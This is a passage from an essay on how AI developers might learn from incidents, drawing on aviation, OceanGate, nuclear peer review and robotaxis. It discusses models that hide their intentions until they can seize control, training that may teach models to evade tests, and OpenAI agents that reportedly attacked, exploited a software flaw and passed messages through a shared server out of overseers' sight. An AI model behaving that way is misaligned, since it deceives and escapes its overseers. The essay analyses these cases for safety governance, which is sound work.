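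Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, gives a better reason for optimism in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). He accepts that AI could eventually be capable of causing extinction, but he expects its abilities and responsibilities to grow gradually. An AI trusted with an intern's work will later do a manager's, and people will see increasingly large failures along the way. He thinks it very unlikely that every model would hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. If disaster came, he wrote, it would be because humanity "had many shots and missed them all", not because it had only one.

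A commenter on Barak's essay described how those chances might disappear. Suppose AIs can reliably conceal their intentions above some level of ability, X, but can seize control only at a higher level, Y. Researchers could catch and study deceptive models below X, but their findings would have to hold up to Y, and between the two levels deceptive models would look trustworthy. If Y came before X, clumsy attempts to seize control would reveal the danger before AIs could reliably hide their intentions. Nobody knows which level would come first. AI systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others, which makes a botched early attempt more likely but does not guarantee one.

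#### What small failures have revealed

Evidence from other fields indicates that a small failure predicts a large one when both have the same cause, but protects people only when somebody understands it. The near miss at Dulles had the same cause as the TWA crash, but United did not realise that the procedure itself had to change.

Yudkowsky and Soares's *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* describes a case in which people measured a warning but did not know what it meant. OceanGate used the submersible *Titan* to take paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Critics warned that its carbon-fibre hull could fail, and OceanGate answered that sensors would monitor it. In January 2018 David Lochridge, the company's director of marine operations, objected that monitoring was not enough because the hull could collapse within milliseconds. The company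 fired him. On a dive in July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang and the sensors recorded a lasting change in the strain on the hull, but OceanGate continued diving. In June 2023 the hull imploded, killing all five people on board.

Outside engineers at least understood the material OceanGate used well enough to warn about it in advance and examine it afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anybody could do the same for AI. In *Will there be warning shots?* (August 2025), they contrast AI with the Apollo programme. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen, and built a spacecraft that reached the Moon. When an AI model misbehaves, they write, its developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what went wrong.

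Bumpers, a plan published on Anthropic's alignment blog, proposes that researchers test a model for signs that it has acquired the wrong goals, go back and correct its training if they find any, and repeat the process until the signs stop. Bumpers expects this to work after a fairly small number of rounds and proposes continued monitoring once the model is in use. But if the signs stop, it is hard to know whether the training fixed the problem or taught the model to avoid whatever the tests detect. Similarly, a fall in pilots' reports could mean that there are fewer problems or that pilots are reporting fewer of them.

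The investigation at OpenAI produced at least a rough explanation of why the agents had attacked, which is more than Yudkowsky and Soares thought possible a year earlier. The smaller failures in May were also a warning of the larger one in July, since they had the same cause. This supports Barak's view that there will be failures to learn from. But OpenAI's staff saw the message board and let the testing continue, which supports his critics' view that people may not learn from them.

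Yudkowsky and Soares expect a worse response to larger shocks. They point out that the COVID-19 pandemic did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory accident as its cause. They think the first AI disaster will probably involve a fairly weak system, and that companies could present it as a reason to build stronger ones. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, a company might argue that it urgently needed better AI for defence. People would be more likely to draw the right conclusion if they had decided beforehand what sort of incident should stop development.

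Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt the development of more powerful AI because no inquiry could help after the kind of failure they describe. Barak's position depends heavily on openness, because he is counting on developers to correct course as failures grow. To do that, they have to hear about one another's failures while those are still small. A company that hides an escaped agent deprives everyone of a chance to correct course.

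### When publicity helps attackers

A full account of a weakness in a computer system can cause the harm it was meant to prevent, because criminals may read it and exploit the weakness. A report on a plane hitting a mountain does not carry this risk, since the mountain cannot use the information. Security researchers have long handled the problem through *coordinated disclosure*. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and the details become public once users have had a chance to install it. The finder usually sets a deadline so that the maker cannot delay indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days.

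The aim is to keep the period of danger short:

period of danger = date users install the fix − date attackers can use the flaw

If users install the fix before attackers can use the flaw, nobody is exposed. Publishing the flaw too early lets attackers use it sooner. Waiting too long is also risky, because attackers may find the flaw themselves while users don't know they need protection.

The method came under strain in October 2026. Security researchers using AI models from OpenAI and Google had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, and reported them privately. The Next Web reported that PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. Word of the flaws had already leaked, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before the fixes were installed. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026),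 the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the release, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers, but no mass attack.

The PHP flaws were discovered and fixed because researchers told the right people. The leak showed that a private warning may not stay private for long, but not that secrecy would have been safer, since anyone with similar AI models might have found the same flaws. AI also shortens the safe period because a published fix reveals which lines of code have changed, and an AI model can help an attacker work backwards from those lines to the flaw.

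Weaknesses in encryption are harder to handle because there may be no quick fix. Banks, governments and phone makers can take years to replace an encryption method, and attackers can store encrypted messages now to decrypt later. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses their models had found. They had told the US government about the findings, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. They restricted access to the details and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause such research, but their statement did not announce a pause.

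Withholding these details is easy to defend, but it is harder to judge how long the secrecy should last or whether the companies have told everyone who needs to prepare. A software maker usually knows when whoever found a flaw will publish it, but the statement gave outsiders no such date. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume a discovery will stay within one country or a few companies.

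Most of what investigators need to publish about an AI incident carries much less risk. When OpenAI found that its agents had exploited a flaw in JFrog's software, it told JFrog, as coordinated disclosure requires. Other developers could have learned that agents were passing messages through a shared server without learning how to exploit the flaw. An investigator could immediately give technical details to those who need them, promptly publish findings about management failures, and set a date for reviewing whatever remained secret. Somebody other than the company should decide what to withhold, because a company can easily mistake information that would embarrass it for information that would be dangerous to publish.

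### Sharing among rivals

Airlines compete for passengers, but they do not advertise that their planes are safer than a rival's. In 1997 airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which decided early on that its members would not compete on safety. Higgins describes how they pooled data to find hazards before anyone died, and proposes a similar body for AI. He also suggests a button that would let users report an unsafe answer to both that body and the AI company.

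The airlines had good reasons to agree. A crash makes people nervous about flying with any airline. Many airlines also operate the same aircraft, so one company's discovery about a faulty part is useful to the others, and sharing it does little to help a rival win passengers.

Companies that run driverless taxis have no such agreement. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped, but its software did not detect that she was underneath, and it dragged her 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise left the dragging out of its crash report. The company lost its operating permit, and General Motors later closed it down.

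Eight months later, a car run by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, struck a metal barrier while turning. It also tried to pull over, pushing the barrier along the sides of five parked vehicles. In *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Aleksandar Bauranov sees a pattern in these and later incidents, in which robotaxis kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets. Passengers have also repeatedly opened doors into traffic, and Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in one school year.

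Bauranov blames a lack of learning between companies, but Waymo must have heard about the Cruise accident, which was national news. The problem was that nothing required Waymo to act on it. If an aircraft has a dangerous fault, the FAA can order every airline that flies it to fix the fault and prove that it has done so. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicles, can make a manufacturer recall a defective design, but it has no equivalent way to make every robotaxi company test for a rival's mistake. Bauranov wants Congress to let the agency describe the unsafe behaviour, set a deadline and leave each company to find its own solution. This would suit AI agents, since a company could confirm, without revealing how it trains its agents, that they cannot use a shared server as a message board.

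But rivals usually do not hear about near misses. The agency's reporting order covers crashes, but not sudden braking, failing sensors or occasions when a remote operator had to take over. According to Bauranov, robotaxi companies have no confidential way to report such events without fear of punishment. Some would probably hold back even if they had one. Tesla already redacts the descriptions of its crashes in the agency's public database.

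AI developers are in some ways more like aircraft makers than airlines. Each developer designs its own product, and an honest explanation of a failure may reveal valuable training methods. Developers also have less reason than airlines to fear a competitor's failure. A crash at one airline may put people off flying, but when the robotaxi company Cruise closed, Waymo lost a competitor. A large enough AI accident could still bring strict rules or public hostility for every developer. This gives them a common interest in preventing one, though they may not feel it strongly until after it happens.

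### Closed peer review in nuclear power

The American nuclear industry recognized its common interest in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misled by their instruments had cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they recovered in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, urged the company to give operators clearer instructions. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island found that the company had not done so by the time operators there, running another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, made the same mistake. The case closely resembles that of United's warning before the TWA crash.

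Later that year the companies that owned nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies' plants, visit each site about every two years. They watch people work, compare the plant with the best in the industry and give it a grade. The institute also circulates lessons from equipment failures and mistakes, and checks whether plants have applied them.

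The public does not see the grades or the reports. Joseph Rees's study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how chief executives learn the results in front of one another, so the head of a badly run plant faces people who could all suffer from an accident there. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, may see the institute's findings, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold institute reports from a campaign group that had requested them.

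Secrecy gives managers less reason to hide problems from the inspectors, and inspectors less reason to soften their criticism. The arrangement resembles the confidential reports that pilots send to NASA, except that somebody checks whether the plant improves. Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell steeply over the next two decades. But the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so the decline cannot all be attributed to the institute.

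Peer pressure has failed too. The institute privately criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but they did not change. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. The institute's complaints helped to remove the company's leaders only after that order. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the early warning, found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither the institute nor the NRC had caught it. Outsiders could not judge whether the institute's reviews of the plant had been any good.

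Closed peer review works in nuclear power, where a regulator also publishes its own inspection findings and can shut a plant down. A company that ignores its peers therefore risks government action. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended that oil companies create a similar institute. It also noted that oil companies compete more directly than nuclear operators and have more technical secrets to protect, which is also true of AI developers.

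The nearest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, worrying new capabilities and weaknesses in their models. Like the nuclear institute, it is an industry body that lets competitors exchange sensitive information without publishing it. That could be valuable when a company discovers a new way to bypass a model's safeguards and others need to know the same day.

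The resemblance is limited. The agreement does not send staff from one company to inspect another, grade how well each manages its risks or link insurance prices to the results. No regulator backs it with the power to stop a dangerous training run, and developers can choose not to join. METR's public review of incidents, to which OpenAI and three competitors contributed, came closer to shared learning, but OpenAI's agents kept using their message board for weeks afterwards. In the nuclear industry, a team from rival plants would eventually have checked how OpenAI had responded.
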